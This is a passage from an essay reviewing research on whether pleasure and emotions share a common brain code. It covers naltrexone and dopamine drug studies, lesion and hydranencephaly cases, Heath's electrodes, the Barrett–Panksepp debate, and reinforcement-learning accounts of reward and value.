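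The author relies heavily on where the shared signals occur in the brain to show that they represent value. The areas with a shared code for pleasantness are largely those that respond to value in choice, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum. But Chikazoe's results call this kind of inference into question. The ventral temporal cortex responded to the pleasantness of both pictures and tastes without using a shared code for them, so an area could also respond to both pleasantness and value without the two being the same.

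People may put their pleasures on one scale only when they need to compare them. Chikazoe's participants weren't choosing between anything, but they had to rate every picture and taste on the same pair of scales. This meant converting each experience into a comparable number, and the shared code might reflect that conversion. In the experiment with pictures and sounds that found no shared code, pleasantness was incidental to the task. Many other differences between the experiments could also explain the different results, so it would be worth repeating Chikazoe's experiment without the ratings.

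Johnson's view requires that pleasures have something in common while people are simply enjoying them, so a code that appears only when people compare things would be a serious disappointment for him.

### Drugs that change pleasure

Drugs can show whether a brain chemical contributes to pleasure. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, much as naloxone does in the rat experiments, and people can safely take it as a pill. If opioids amplify pleasure in people too, naltrexone should make many different things less enjoyable.

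Some results fit this prediction. In 2016, Marie Eikemo and colleagues gave 30 men morphine, naltrexone and a placebo on different days and asked them to rate sugar solutions. Morphine made the sweetest solution more pleasant, and naltrexone made it less pleasant. Olga Chelnokova and colleagues published a similar experiment in 2014, using photographs of women. Men liked the most attractive faces more on morphine and less on naltrexone. The pleasures of sweetness and beauty seem to depend at least partly on the same chemical system.

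A larger experiment had less straightforward results. In 2020, Sebastian Korb and colleagues gave 131 volunteers naltrexone, a placebo, or amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors. The volunteers squeezed a device to earn sweet drinks or a gentle stroke on the arm, while electrodes on their faces picked up slight smiles and frowns. Both drugs made people squeeze less hard, but only naltrexone made them smile less when they received a reward they liked. These results largely fit the rat experiments, which suggest that dopamine affects 'wanting' and opioids affect both 'wanting' and 'liking'. However, neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards.

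The results for music follow a similar pattern. In 2017, Adiel Mallik and colleagues found in a small experiment that naltrexone dulled both happy and sad reactions to music. When Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues tried again in 2023 with 21 people, naltrexone didn't reduce the pleasure they reported or the number of times the music gave them chills. Oxycodone, which stimulates opioid receptors, didn't increase either. The drugs did change how much people sweated in response to the music, a sign of emotional arousal.

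An experiment with 21 people would miss a moderate drug effect on pleasure, half a standard deviation, almost half the time. Still, two teams have found that opioid drugs changed bodily reactions to a reward without detectably changing the pleasure people reported. Perhaps ratings are too crude to register a small loss of pleasure, or perhaps opioids matter more to 'liking' than to the conscious feeling of pleasure.

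Brain scans add to the evidence that opioids are involved in the response to music. In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers inject a slightly radioactive tracer that attaches to a particular receptor, and the scanner shows where it collects. Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues (2025), in *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, found that more of the tracer attached to mu-opioid receptors in the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) when people listened to music they enjoyed. This is good evidence that the opioid system responds to music, but it is less clear how, because opioids released by the brain usually compete with the tracer, so less of it should attach.

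PET also can't show whether people need this response to enjoy the music. Opioids might be active whenever a favourite song plays but contribute little to the pleasure, which would make Putkinen's result compatible with Mas-Herrero's.

Dopamine's role in pleasure is less clear. Rats with hardly any dopamine still react normally to sugar, but dopamine does seem to affect how much people enjoy music. In a 2019 study by Laura Ferreri and colleagues, 27 participants enjoyed music more after taking levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and less after taking risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. They were also willing to spend more of their own money on songs after levodopa and less after risperidone. In *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans*, Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues (2026) used PET to show that music engages one family of dopamine receptors.

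Music may be different from sugar. Much of its pleasure comes from waiting for a chorus to return or a chord to resolve, so it may be impossible to enjoy a song without 'wanting' what comes next. If so, dopamine would affect musical pleasure through anticipation but could still have no effect on how pleasant sugar tastes. It would also mean that two pleasures can depend on different mixtures of chemicals, which would count against the idea that the brain produces all pleasure in the same way.

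### People who don't enjoy music

Some people get no pleasure from music, though they hear it well and enjoy other things. Mas-Herrero and colleagues studied ten of them in 2014, along with ten people who enjoyed music an average amount and ten who enjoyed it unusually strongly. Those who didn't enjoy music could tell whether a piece was meant to be happy or sad, but their hearts and skin hardly responded to it. They responded to a game played for money just as the other two groups did.

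In 2016, Noelia Martínez-Molina and colleagues scanned 45 people from three such groups. In those who didn't enjoy music, the nucleus accumbens responded normally when they won money but only weakly to music. Its activity was also less closely coordinated with activity in the part of the cortex that processes sound. The nucleus accumbens seems to work in these people, but what they hear may have little influence on it.

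A selective loss doesn't by itself show that pleasures share a circuit. If music and money had entirely separate pleasure systems, some people would presumably enjoy one and not the other. The scans are better evidence for a shared circuit, because the nucleus accumbens responds to money in everybody and to music in people who enjoy it. But these scans, like others, can't rule out that separate neurons within that area produce the two pleasures.

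### Pleasure after brain damage

Activity in the OFC tracks pleasure well, but people mostly keep their pleasures when it is damaged. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons performed prefrontal lobotomies on thousands of patients, removing or disconnecting most of the prefrontal lobe. According to Berridge and Kringelbach, the patients' judgement suffered, but as far as anybody could tell they kept most of their capacity for pleasure. People with similarly large injuries from strokes and tumours do too.

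One patient had lost the hippocampus, the amygdala, the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the front of the insula and part of the cingulate cortex. These include most of the areas where researchers have looked for a shared code. He still preferred some people's company to others' and was frightened of syringes. While playing games with researchers, he told them, "I have a strong feeling of happiness".

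Nobody measured these patients' pleasure as carefully as researchers measure a rat's tongue movements, so a moderate loss might have gone unnoticed. But if the brain produced pleasure in the OFC, removing it should have had an obvious effect. It seems more likely that the OFC receives information about pleasure from elsewhere and uses it for tasks such as remembering what was good, comparing options and deciding what to do.

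Damage deeper in the brain may be more serious. In 2006, Jeffrey Miller and colleagues described a man with damage to the globus pallidus, which lies directly above the ventral pallidum, on both sides of the brain. He reported that he no longer enjoyed anything and that his craving for drugs and alcohol had disappeared. This fits the finding that rats stop 'liking' sugar after damage to the ventral pallidum. However, it is only one case, and the injury didn't follow the borders of any one structure.

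Children with hydranencephaly are born with almost no cortex, and fluid fills most of the space where the upper part of the brain should be. One six-year-old boy had no brain tissue in front of the thalamus except for small remnants of the temporal lobes. He smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him, and he reacted much more intensely to people than to favourite toys or music. Other children with the condition laugh, fuss, arch their backs and cry, and adults who know them well can play games with them that build from smiling to great excitement.

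Children with very little cortex still show 'liking', and they show it for company and music as well as food, a wider range than a rat's reaction to sugar. We can't be sure that they feel pleasure, because they can't describe it, and anyone who thinks consciousness requires a cortex will say they don't. But their behaviour is much richer than a reflex, and it is hard to see what further evidence of pleasure they could give.

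If they do feel pleasure, the shared code that Chikazoe found in the OFC is at most one of the brain's records of pleasure and can't be pleasure itself.

### "Pleasure electrodes"

Some people have had electrodes implanted in the parts of the brain that rats will work to stimulate. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted them in dozens of patients in New Orleans from the 1950s onwards. No ethics committee would approve his experiments now. His best-known patient, a young man he called B-19, pressed a button to stimulate himself as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and protested when the researchers took the button away.

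Heath wrote that B-19 felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth" and described him as overwhelmed by euphoria. Berridge has argued that this was Heath's interpretation. B-19 felt sexually aroused and wanted to press the button again, but Heath's reports don't record B-19 exclaiming at how good it felt. The stimulation also never produced the orgasm he seemed to be working towards.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also gave her erotic sensations, and at times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. The stimulation often made her anxious and intensely thirsty, and she sometimes begged her relatives to keep the device away from her.

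Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that the classic electrodes may not have produced much pleasure. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because B-19 reported something pleasant and sexual arousal is usually enjoyable. But neither patient's pleasure seems to have been nearly as strong as the urge to press the button. Someone who tried to find the best possible experience by looking for the button people pressed most might have ended up with something like the woman's electrode.

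### One scale with separate entry routes

The human evidence fits reasonably well with the idea that the brain evaluates different things separately and then sends the results to a common system. One circuit might evaluate tastes, another music and another faces. This would explain why Chikazoe found codes specific to taste and to vision as well as a shared one, and why people can lose their enjoyment of music while still responding to money. It would also explain how a drug such as naltrexone can affect responses to both sugar and attractive faces.

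The lesion cases mean that this common system can't consist only of the frontal cortex. It would need a part deep in the brain that can produce pleasure, or at least 'liking', without the cortex. The shared codes in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex would belong to a later stage that helps people compare and choose. So far, researchers have evidence of overlap in the deeper part but not of a shared code there, since most pattern analyses across the senses found a shared code only in the cortex.

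A common system wouldn't explain why pleasures feel so different. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls suggests that there may be about 100 inborn rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes and able to produce its own type of feeling. He points out that the taste of ice cream is nothing like a pleasant touch, and neither is much like love. Johnson could reply that these feelings share their pleasantness and differ in everything else, but no experiment so far has separated the pleasantness of a feeling from the rest of it.

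A common system also would not explain why particular things affect it. The fact that music and sugar both affect the nucleus accumbens does not explain why a minor chord moves one listener and bores another, or why a boy with almost no cortex prefers people to toys. That information must be in the separate circuits or in what they have learned, so even a complete description of the common system would leave it out.

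## Evidence that emotions are constructed

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, thinks evolution did not give people separate circuits for fear, anger and joy. According to her constructionist account, the brain builds each episode of emotion from general ingredients, including concepts that people learn. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who spent decades stimulating animals' brains, thought instead that evolution had provided seven emotional systems. If people do have a separate inborn circuit for each emotion, a list of these circuits might be a fairly short description of what they are born to care about.

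People usually value what they love, grieve for or fear losing, so if emotions were innate, some human values probably would be too. Emotions and values are still distinct, since a judge can value fairness without feeling much about it.

### Barrett's theory

The brain has to keep the body supplied with oxygen, water, salt and sugar. Waiting for a shortage would be dangerous, so the brain acts in advance. For example, it starts raising blood pressure as a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Physiologists call this allostasis. In her 2017 paper on the theory of constructed emotion, Barrett treats allostasis as the brain's central task and argues that emotions are part of how the brain carries it out.

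To predict what the body will need, the brain also has to predict what is about to happen. It uses past experience to guess which sights, sounds and bodily sensations are coming, and begins to prepare a response. If the guess doesn't match what arrives, the brain revises it.

The heart, lungs and gut send the brain far more signals than anyone could attend to. People mostly notice a rough summary of these signals, which constructionists call core affect. It has only two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant someone feels) and arousal (how calm or worked up they are), and it is always present, even when people wouldn't describe themselves as emotional.

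Learned concepts turn core affect into a particular emotion. Suppose a woman's heart is pounding as she waits to give a speech. If her brain draws on memories of dreading an exam, she feels afraid and may look for the exit. If it draws on memories of looking forward to a party, she feels excited. If it draws on memories of drinking too much coffee, she merely notices her heart. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues (2012), in *The brain basis of emotion*, add that people sometimes experience core affect as a property of something else, as when a painting looks garish or a stranger seems nasty.

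In this theory, a concept is a set of past experiences that the brain assembles to fit the situation, and those experiences may have little in common physically. Barrett and Lida compare emotions to the category of food in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*. A dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in a lawn and a flower in a bouquet, depending on how someone wants to use it. Similarly, fear of a snake and fear of a tax inspector may belong to the same category only because people treat them alike and use the same word for both.

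Barrett has changed her mind about the order of these steps. In her earlier theory, the brain turned a feeling of core affect into an emotion by categorising it. Barrett and Lida now say instead that the brain works out valence and arousal while making sense of the situation. In that case, the woman's pounding heart isn't unpleasant until her brain treats it as a sign of danger. Other constructionists still write as if affect came first. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 paper that adopts Barrett's theory, lists affective sensations from inside the body among the ingredients of emotion.

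Edmund Rolls, who thinks genes specify about 100 rewards and punishers, argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that Barrett's theory relies too heavily on signals from the body and doesn't start from rewards and punishers. Lindquist and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They say people can have core affect without working nerves from the body, as long as their brains have learned from experience what bodily changes are like.

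The objection about rewards is harder to answer. A concept might explain why a pounding heart becomes fear rather than excitement, but something must also explain why injury is bad in the first place. Allostasis provides the general aim of keeping the body in good order, but a complete theory would still have to specify which bodily states count as good and how the brain recognises them. Rolls tries to supply this with an inborn rule.

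### Emotions in brain scans

Lindquist and colleagues tested whether particular brain areas correspond to particular emotions, as many researchers had believed. By their criteria, an area that produces fear should become active in every instance of fear and in no other emotion. They combined brain-imaging experiments published between 1990 and 2007 in which people felt anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness, or saw or heard somebody else expressing one of these emotions.

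The amygdala, widely regarded as the brain's fear center, didn't consistently become more active when people felt afraid, but it did when they felt disgust. Its activity also rose more consistently when people perceived fear in others than when they perceived other emotions. Lindquist and colleagues think the amygdala responds to anything that might matter and that the brain can't yet interpret. This could explain its response to both frightened faces and disgusting pictures, since both are unusual sights.

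The other proposed regions were not specific to one emotion either. The anterior insula, supposedly the region for disgust, was also active on the left side when people felt angry. The anterior cingulate cortex, which some researchers had linked to sadness, was no more consistently active in sadness than in other emotions. Every area that was active in one emotion was active in at least one other.

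Studies of people with brain damage also suggest that the amygdala isn't the seat of fear. One woman who had lost it on both sides of her brain felt no fear when researchers showed her live snakes and spiders. But in 2013, she and two other people with similar damage all panicked when Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked them to inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel as if they are suffocating.

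This evidence is much stronger against the idea that each emotion has a single brain area than against the idea of inborn circuits. Like Bartra and colleagues, Lindquist's team counted peaks of activity within 10 millimetres of each point, so they could have missed small neighbouring circuits. They concede that it is practically impossible to check a small midbrain structure such as the periaqueductal gray for separate circuits in this way. They also set very strict conditions. In 2010, Katherine Vytal and Stephan Hamann asked instead whether emotions differ in their typical patterns of activity. They combined 83 experiments and concluded that emotions do differ in this way.

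Lindquist and colleagues also found that brain areas involved in memory, language and attention were more active during emotions than in neutral conditions, and concluded that these areas help produce emotions. But some of this activity may be a result of the emotion, since an angry person may talk to himself more than a calm one does. To show that language helps produce anger, researchers would have to interfere with language and see whether the anger changes.

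### Emotions in the body

Even if emotions don't have their own brain areas, they might still have their own bodily signatures, such as a racing heart and sweaty palms for fear. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 202 experiments, which had 8,443 participants in total. Experimenters had made people angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad, for example with films, memories or harassment, and measured responses such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating.

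Many responses were similar across emotions. Brief bursts of sweating increased by 0.45 to 0.61 standard deviations in all five emotions. Heart rate rose by about half a standard deviation in anger and fear and by about a third in happiness and sadness, but hardly changed in disgust. Emotions therefore differ somewhat on average, but none had a unique response.

Responses also varied greatly within each emotion. For heart rate in fear, about 83 per cent of the variation between results could not be explained by sampling error. Siegel and colleagues checked whether differences in the participants, procedures or quality of the experiments explained the variation. None of these accounted for more than 5 per cent of the variation in any emotion they could test.

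They then trained a program to recognise an emotion from all the measurements together, with neutral sessions as a sixth category. It was right in 76 of 241 cases. Since 75 of the cases were anger, a program that answered "anger" every time would have done almost as well. But on average the program identified about 25 per cent of the cases in each category, while random guessing would identify 17 per cent. The data were poor because most experiments had measured only a few responses and Siegel and colleagues had to estimate the missing values, so a program with complete recordings of individual people might do better.

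According to Barrett, this variation is a normal part of emotion. An angry person may shout, sulk, smile or plan revenge, and each requires something different from the heart and lungs. That is plausible, but the variation could also be noise. To support Barrett's explanation, researchers need to show that bodily responses vary with what people are preparing to do. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that existing experiments can't establish this.

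Researchers who had expected clearer bodily patterns have found similar results for pleasant emotions. In 2010, Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies and concluded that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. In *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions* (2022), Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues combined 180 studies of 11 pleasant emotions, including awe, pride and amusement. Across 6,546 people, they found weak and highly variable responses.

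### Faces, voices and emotion words

A well-known argument for inborn emotions is that people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions. In many of the classic experiments, participants matched a face to a word or story from a short list. Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues suspected that participants were getting the answers from the lists.

In a 2014 study, Americans and people from remote Himba communities in Namibia sorted 36 photographs of faces into piles by emotion. Six actors had each posed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. The Americans produced roughly the expected piles. The Himba grouped most of the smiling faces together, and most of the wide-eyed ones, but mixed up many of the others. They also tended to describe what the people in the photographs were doing, such as laughing or looking at something, rather than what they were feeling. When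 the researchers named the emotions beforehand, both groups came closer to the expected piles, but large differences remained.

Gendron's team also played recordings of Westerners' emotional sounds, such as screams and sighs, to the Himba. The Himba rarely chose the expected emotion words, but usually agreed about whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant. When they had to match a sound to an emotion, they did better than chance only if the wrong answer differed from the right one in valence alone.

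Disa Sauter and colleagues had tested the Himba earlier and found that they recognised several emotions in voices. They later reported that the Himba did so even when the wrong answer had the same valence as the right one. The disagreement is partly about procedure. Sauter's participants could listen to a story several times until they could explain what its main character felt, before matching it to a sound. Sauter thinks this ensured that people understood the task, while Gendron thinks it may have taught them the concept. Both readings are reasonable, and these experiments don't show which is right.

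Alan Cowen and colleagues ran a far larger test in 2021. They trained a program to recognise 16 facial expressions and applied it to six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or sports. About 70 per cent of the pattern was the same across 12 regions. So much agreement would be hard to explain if each culture invented its emotional expressions from scratch. But the program had learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, so it could only find expressions they had labelled. The study also didn't measure what anybody in the videos felt.

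Researchers can also test whether concepts matter by studying people with semantic dementia, who gradually forget what words and objects mean. In 2014, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues asked three such patients to sort photographs of emotional faces. The patients mostly made piles for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces, rather than separate piles for anger, fear, disgust and sadness. The sample was very small, and the disease may damage more than concepts. Still, the result fits the Himba experiment with voices, in which people could also judge valence without using the expected emotion categories.

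### Panksepp's seven systems

Panksepp thought Barrett and her colleagues were looking in the wrong place, because the circuits for emotion lie deep in the brain and are easiest to study in animals. He wrote the circuits' names in capitals to distinguish them from everyday words. SEEKING drives animals to explore and pursue rewards. RAGE produces attack, and FEAR produces escape. LUST governs sex, and CARE governs looking after the young. PANIC/GRIEF makes a lost infant cry for its mother, and PLAY makes young animals wrestle and chase each other.

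Panksepp's main evidence came from electrical stimulation. A current in one part of a cat's hypothalamus makes the cat hiss, arch its back and attack, while a current elsewhere makes it stalk and bite silently, as if hunting. In 1971, Panksepp found the same two kinds of attack in rats. The rats pressed a lever to turn on the current that caused quiet biting, but acted to turn off the current that caused angry attacks. He took this as a sign that the current produced good or bad feelings as well as movements.

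Stimulating parts of the midbrain and thalamus makes guinea pigs give the cries they make when alone, and small doses of opioids reduce such crying in puppies, chicks and guinea pigs. Young rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still wrestle, so the basic urge to play doesn't require the parts of the brain where Barrett would expect to find most concepts.

Similar things can happen to people. In 1999, Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they turned on one contact of an electrode deep in her brain, she began to look sad within seconds, then cried and said she no longer wanted to live. Less than 90 seconds after they turned it off, she was back to normal. Nothing in her situation had given her a reason for despair. A constructionist could say the current caused a terrible bodily feeling, which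 her brain interpreted as grief. But this wouldn't explain why, sitting among doctors, she felt grief rather than illness or fear.

Lindquist and colleagues accept that mammals have inborn circuits for freezing, attacking, crying and caring for their young, but deny that any of these circuits is an emotion. A threatened rat may freeze, run, attack or kick bedding, and different circuits control these actions. Humans also show fear by locking the door at night and putting passwords on their bank accounts. Lindquist and colleagues ask which of these many networks would be the fear network, and what use the category would be if they all were.

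Panksepp had a reply to part of this. Weak stimulation of the sites he assigned to FEAR makes an animal freeze, and stronger stimulation of the same sites makes it run, so a single system can produce different actions depending on how active it is. This doesn't explain passwords, but Panksepp thought that learning and the cortex build on the basic systems, which means he could regard a password as a learned way to satisfy an old motive.

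Some stimulation experiments are harder for Panksepp's theory to explain. In 1968, Elliot Valenstein and colleagues stimulated the hypothalamus of rats that ate whenever the current was on. When the researchers removed the food and continued the stimulation, many of the rats began to drink or gnaw wood instead. Panksepp concluded that the current activated SEEKING, which can drive an animal toward whatever is available. That explanation is sensible, but it means the circuit doesn't specify a particular goal. The experiments on desire and dread in the accumbens raise a similar difficulty, since the same injection caused appetite in a quiet room and fear in a noisy one.

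### Emotion states in mice and flies

In 2014, David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs made a more cautious case for emotions in animals. They treat an emotion as a brain state that causes behaviour, bodily changes and sometimes feelings. Animals could have such states without being conscious of them or having words for them. To find these states, Anderson and Adolphs look for general properties, such as growing stronger with a stronger trigger, lasting after the trigger has gone, affecting behaviour in other situations, and having a positive or negative valence.

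In 2015, Anderson's laboratory tested for some of these properties in fruit flies by repeatedly passing a shadow over them. The more shadows passed, the more the flies ran and jumped, and the longer they took to settle afterwards. Hungry flies left their food when the shadows came, and stayed away longer after more shadows. These reactions continued after the last shadow, when a reflex would have stopped. The experiment doesn't settle whether the flies' state should be called "fear", and it gives no reason to think they felt anything.

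The failure to find an anger circuit in brain scans is weak evidence that none exists. Experiments with mice have found cells that trigger attacks, but such cells occupy far too small an area for an ordinary human scan to pick out. In 2011, Anderson's team used light to activate neurons in part of the hypothalamus of male mice, which then attacked other males, females and even an inflated glove. In a later experiment on a more specific group of neurons, weak light tended to make mice mount another mouse, while strong light made them attack.

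These results suggest that evolution built in more than a general ability to predict the body's needs. They don't settle what human anger is. A man who spends a year on a lawsuit may have similar neurons in his hypothalamus, but nobody has shown that those neurons are active throughout the year or that they explain why he is suing.

### Reading emotions from brain activity

An emotion might also correspond to a pattern spread across the brain. Researchers test this by training a program on brain scans labelled with emotions and then having it identify the emotions in new scans. In 2015, Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar did this with people who watched films and listened to music that produced one of seven states. The program identified the correct state more than twice as often as guessing would.

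Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, found a pattern of brain activity for each of five emotions across 148 published studies with 2,159 participants. Their model identified which emotion a study was about roughly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This seems to conflict with the work of Lindquist and colleagues, who did not find a separate brain area for each emotion. But the researchers argued that the patterns fit constructionist accounts, because each one combined activity from many general-purpose networks and relied heavily on the cortex. Tor Wager, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Ajay Satpute, who were among the researchers, all support or have worked on such accounts.

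Constructionists have another reason not to treat a successful classifier as evidence for a circuit. Suppose a brain has six voxels, and each episode of anger activates only one of the first three, while each episode of fear activates only one of the last three. A program can distinguish anger from fear perfectly by checking which half is active. The average pattern for anger is weak activity in all of the first three voxels, but no episode of anger looks like that, and two episodes of anger may share no active voxel. In 2017, Elizabeth Clark-Polner, Barrett and a colleague made this argument about published studies that claimed to find signatures of basic emotions.

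They are right that a pattern can identify a category without being present in each of its members. But in the example, the first three voxels are related to anger in some way, and it would be worth finding out how. The classifier might be detecting a shared motive, such as an urge to fight back. It might equally be responding to a difference in the materials, if frightening films tend to be darker than happy ones, for instance, or to a concept that all the participants learned from the same culture.

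In 2020, Bahar Azari and colleagues, including Barrett, analysed data from the brain, the body and people's reports of their feelings, both with and without emotion labels. Programs trained on the labels identified emotions better than chance, but when programs grouped the same data without labels, the groups didn't match the emotions. This suggests that English emotion words aren't the most obvious way to divide up the data. However, grouping without labels can miss a real difference when other differences are larger, just as a program sorting unlabelled photographs of twins might group them by lighting instead of by person.

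Findings about a single emotion depend heavily on what researchers look for. In 2021, Feng Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict fear from activity across the whole brain, using scans of 67 people who were rating how afraid they felt. The model also predicted fear in other groups of people and with other frightening materials. In 2024, Yiyu Wang, Kragel and Satpute showed 21 people videos of heights, spiders and awkward social encounters, and searched for small brain areas whose activity predicted how afraid people felt. They found many, but nearly all predicted fear differently for each kind of threat. Both results could be correct, because fear may have a recognisable overall pattern while most local activity reflects what a person is afraid of.

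### Where the camps agree

Despite their different theories, Barrett and Adolphs published a review of research on facial expressions with three colleagues in 2019. They agreed that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance, but that expressions vary too much between people, situations and cultures for anyone to read an emotion reliably from a face alone. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* notes that newer versions of basic emotion theory also allow for the effects of context, though they still treat typical expressions as signals of specific emotions.

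Few researchers on either side now expect to find one brain area for each emotion. Panksepp's systems were networks, and Wager's patterns covered much of the brain. Both sides accept that mammals have inborn circuits for actions such as freezing and attacking, and that human emotions depend heavily on learning. They still disagree about whether a state such as fear exists in the brain before a person has a concept of it.

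In 2025, Karlijn van Heijst, Mariska Kret and Annemie Ploeger tried to combine the theories by proposing that basic emotion theory explains emotions, as states that regulate the body, while Barrett's theory explains the feelings that result. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied that this misrepresents her theory, which is about the whole emotion and not just the feeling. They called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable" because each rests on different assumptions and needs different tests. *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) argues instead that the theories can complement each other because they address different questions.

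Barrett is probably right that the two theories can't both be completely true. If the brain has a FEAR system that works before any learning, she is wrong about at least one emotion. But much of the evidence is compatible with a mixture, in which inborn circuits produce a few strong tendencies and learned concepts determine most of what people fear, resent or mourn.

### A simple scale with open-ended contents

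Constructionists think emotions are highly varied, but they can still accept a common scale of value, because core affect is very like one. Lindquist and colleagues describe core affect as a barometer of whether things are valuable to an organism in its current situation, and they compare it to Cabanac's idea that feelings are a common currency. The Himba and the patients with semantic dementia both seemed to find valence easier to judge than specific emotions, so valence may also be more universal than the emotion categories of any one language.

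Constructionists don't think the scale has a simple basis in the brain, however. In 2016, Lindquist and colleagues combined 397 imaging studies with 6,827 participants to compare three theories of valence. On the first, activity in a single system rises or falls steadily from unpleasant to pleasant. On the second, separate systems produce pleasant and unpleasant feelings. On the third, which they preferred, a flexible set of regions can produce pleasure on one occasion and displeasure on another. They found little support for the first two. Mostly the same areas were active in both kinds of feeling, which fits the third. But their method couldn't detect different patterns within an area, and studies of these patterns have since found weak signs of a shared code for valence in some of the same areas.

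Somebody could therefore accept that every emotion has a place on one scale and still think there is no limit to what can move a person along it. People in a society without banks can't worry about a bank password, but they can learn to if banks arrive. On this view, we could understand the scale completely and still know almost nothing about what moves people along it. Barrett's recent work goes further, because if the brain works out valence while interpreting a situation, even how pleasant something feels depends partly on learned concepts.

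Johnson could accept all of this, because concepts might determine which experiences are pleasant without changing what pleasantness is. The constructionist evidence is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to work out what people care about from a short list of inborn emotions.

Panksepp's theory lies between the two. He proposed seven inborn emotional systems, each with its own drive and kind of feeling. Some AI researchers have taken this short list as a starting point for machine values. But a name such as CARE covers many mechanisms, including whatever lets a mother recognise an infant and notice that it needs something. SEEKING is even less specific about goals, so knowing that a person has this system wouldn't tell us what that person will seek.

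## Models of how much of value is inborn and how much learned

Nobody is born caring about exam results or bank passwords, so a theory of human values has to explain how people come to care about them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards, provides a precise way to separate what a learner starts with from what it learns.

### Rewards and values

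Whereas a reward function scores each immediate outcome by a fixed rule, a value function is the learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or action will bring. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formula, in which the value of starting in situation s₀ is

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here R is the reward function, s₁ and s₂ are the situations that follow, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

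Suppose a rat's reward function gives 1 for eating a piece of food and 0 for everything else. With a discount of 0.9 per step, food on the first step is worth 1 and food on the second is worth 0.9. A place from which food arrives on the third step is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

The rat has to learn how much each place is worth. A corridor might have a start, a middle and a feeder at the end. As the rat leaves each place, it resets that place's value to the reward it got there plus 0.9 times the current value of the next place. On the first run, only the feeder gains a value, which is 1. Value then spreads backwards to places where the rat has never eaten. The middle becomes worth 0.9 on the second run, and the start becomes worth 0.81 on the third.

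In a more varied world, the same one-line rule produces a much bigger table. If a town has 10,000 places, and the chance of food in each depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the baker is in, there are about ten billion combinations of place and facts to value. A simple program could still calculate every entry from the reward function and an accurate model of the town, so the table adds no information to those. If human values were like this, nearly all their complexity would come from the world.

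Abbeel and Ng say that reinforcement learning is founded on the assumption that the reward function is the most succinct definition of a task. But a succinct reward function can still be hard to write. Both of them could drive, yet they doubted they could specify a reward function for driving well, because it would have to set exact weights on speed, distance from other cars and much else. They add that a driver's true reward may be "personal happiness", which is much shorter in English than it would be in code.

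### Thoughts with scores

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, applies these ideas to people in *Valence & Normativity*. In his model, one part of the brain generates a thought, such as "I'm going to get up", and another part gives it a single number. If the number is positive, the thought stays and the person probably gets up. If it's negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another, probably about staying in bed. Byrnes calls this number valence, but "score" is a less confusing word.

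Because scores belong to thoughts, the same action can have several scores. Going to the gym may score well when thought of as a way to keep a New Year's resolution and badly when thought of as a trip to somewhere loud and cold. Whether the person goes depends partly on which thought comes to mind.

Concepts get scores too. Byrnes suggests that a thought consists of many smaller pieces and that its score is roughly a weighted average of theirs. If someone likes the moon, any thought that involves the moon gets a small boost. He regards a liked concept as a learned shortcut that makes a plan seem better the more it resembles things that have scored well before. Even very vague concepts can be liked or disliked. Byrnes mentions a friend who mostly agrees with him about particular economic policies but dislikes "capitalism", which Byrnes likes.

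Scores spread much as value spread along the rat's corridor. If opening Twitter often leads to a notification that somebody liked a post, opening Twitter becomes attractive. The sequence can also happen entirely in someone's head, so a person who often thinks of one thing right after thinking of another will come to feel similarly about both.

The averaging rule seems to fail when people enjoy the thought of opposing something they hate. Byrnes replies that the enemy as a target of righteous anger is a separate concept with its own high score. That may be true, but if every exception can become a new concept, it's hard to see what would count against the rule. He leaves out further details because he thinks they would do more to help people build powerful AI than to make it safe.

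Byrnes thinks all scores come, directly or indirectly, from innate drives, which are circuits that the genome specifies. Some make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and others underlie compassion, revenge, guilt and the wish to be admired. He guesses there are "probably hundreds more". Goals such as getting out of debt are not inborn, because people have to learn the concept of debt before they can want to be free of it.

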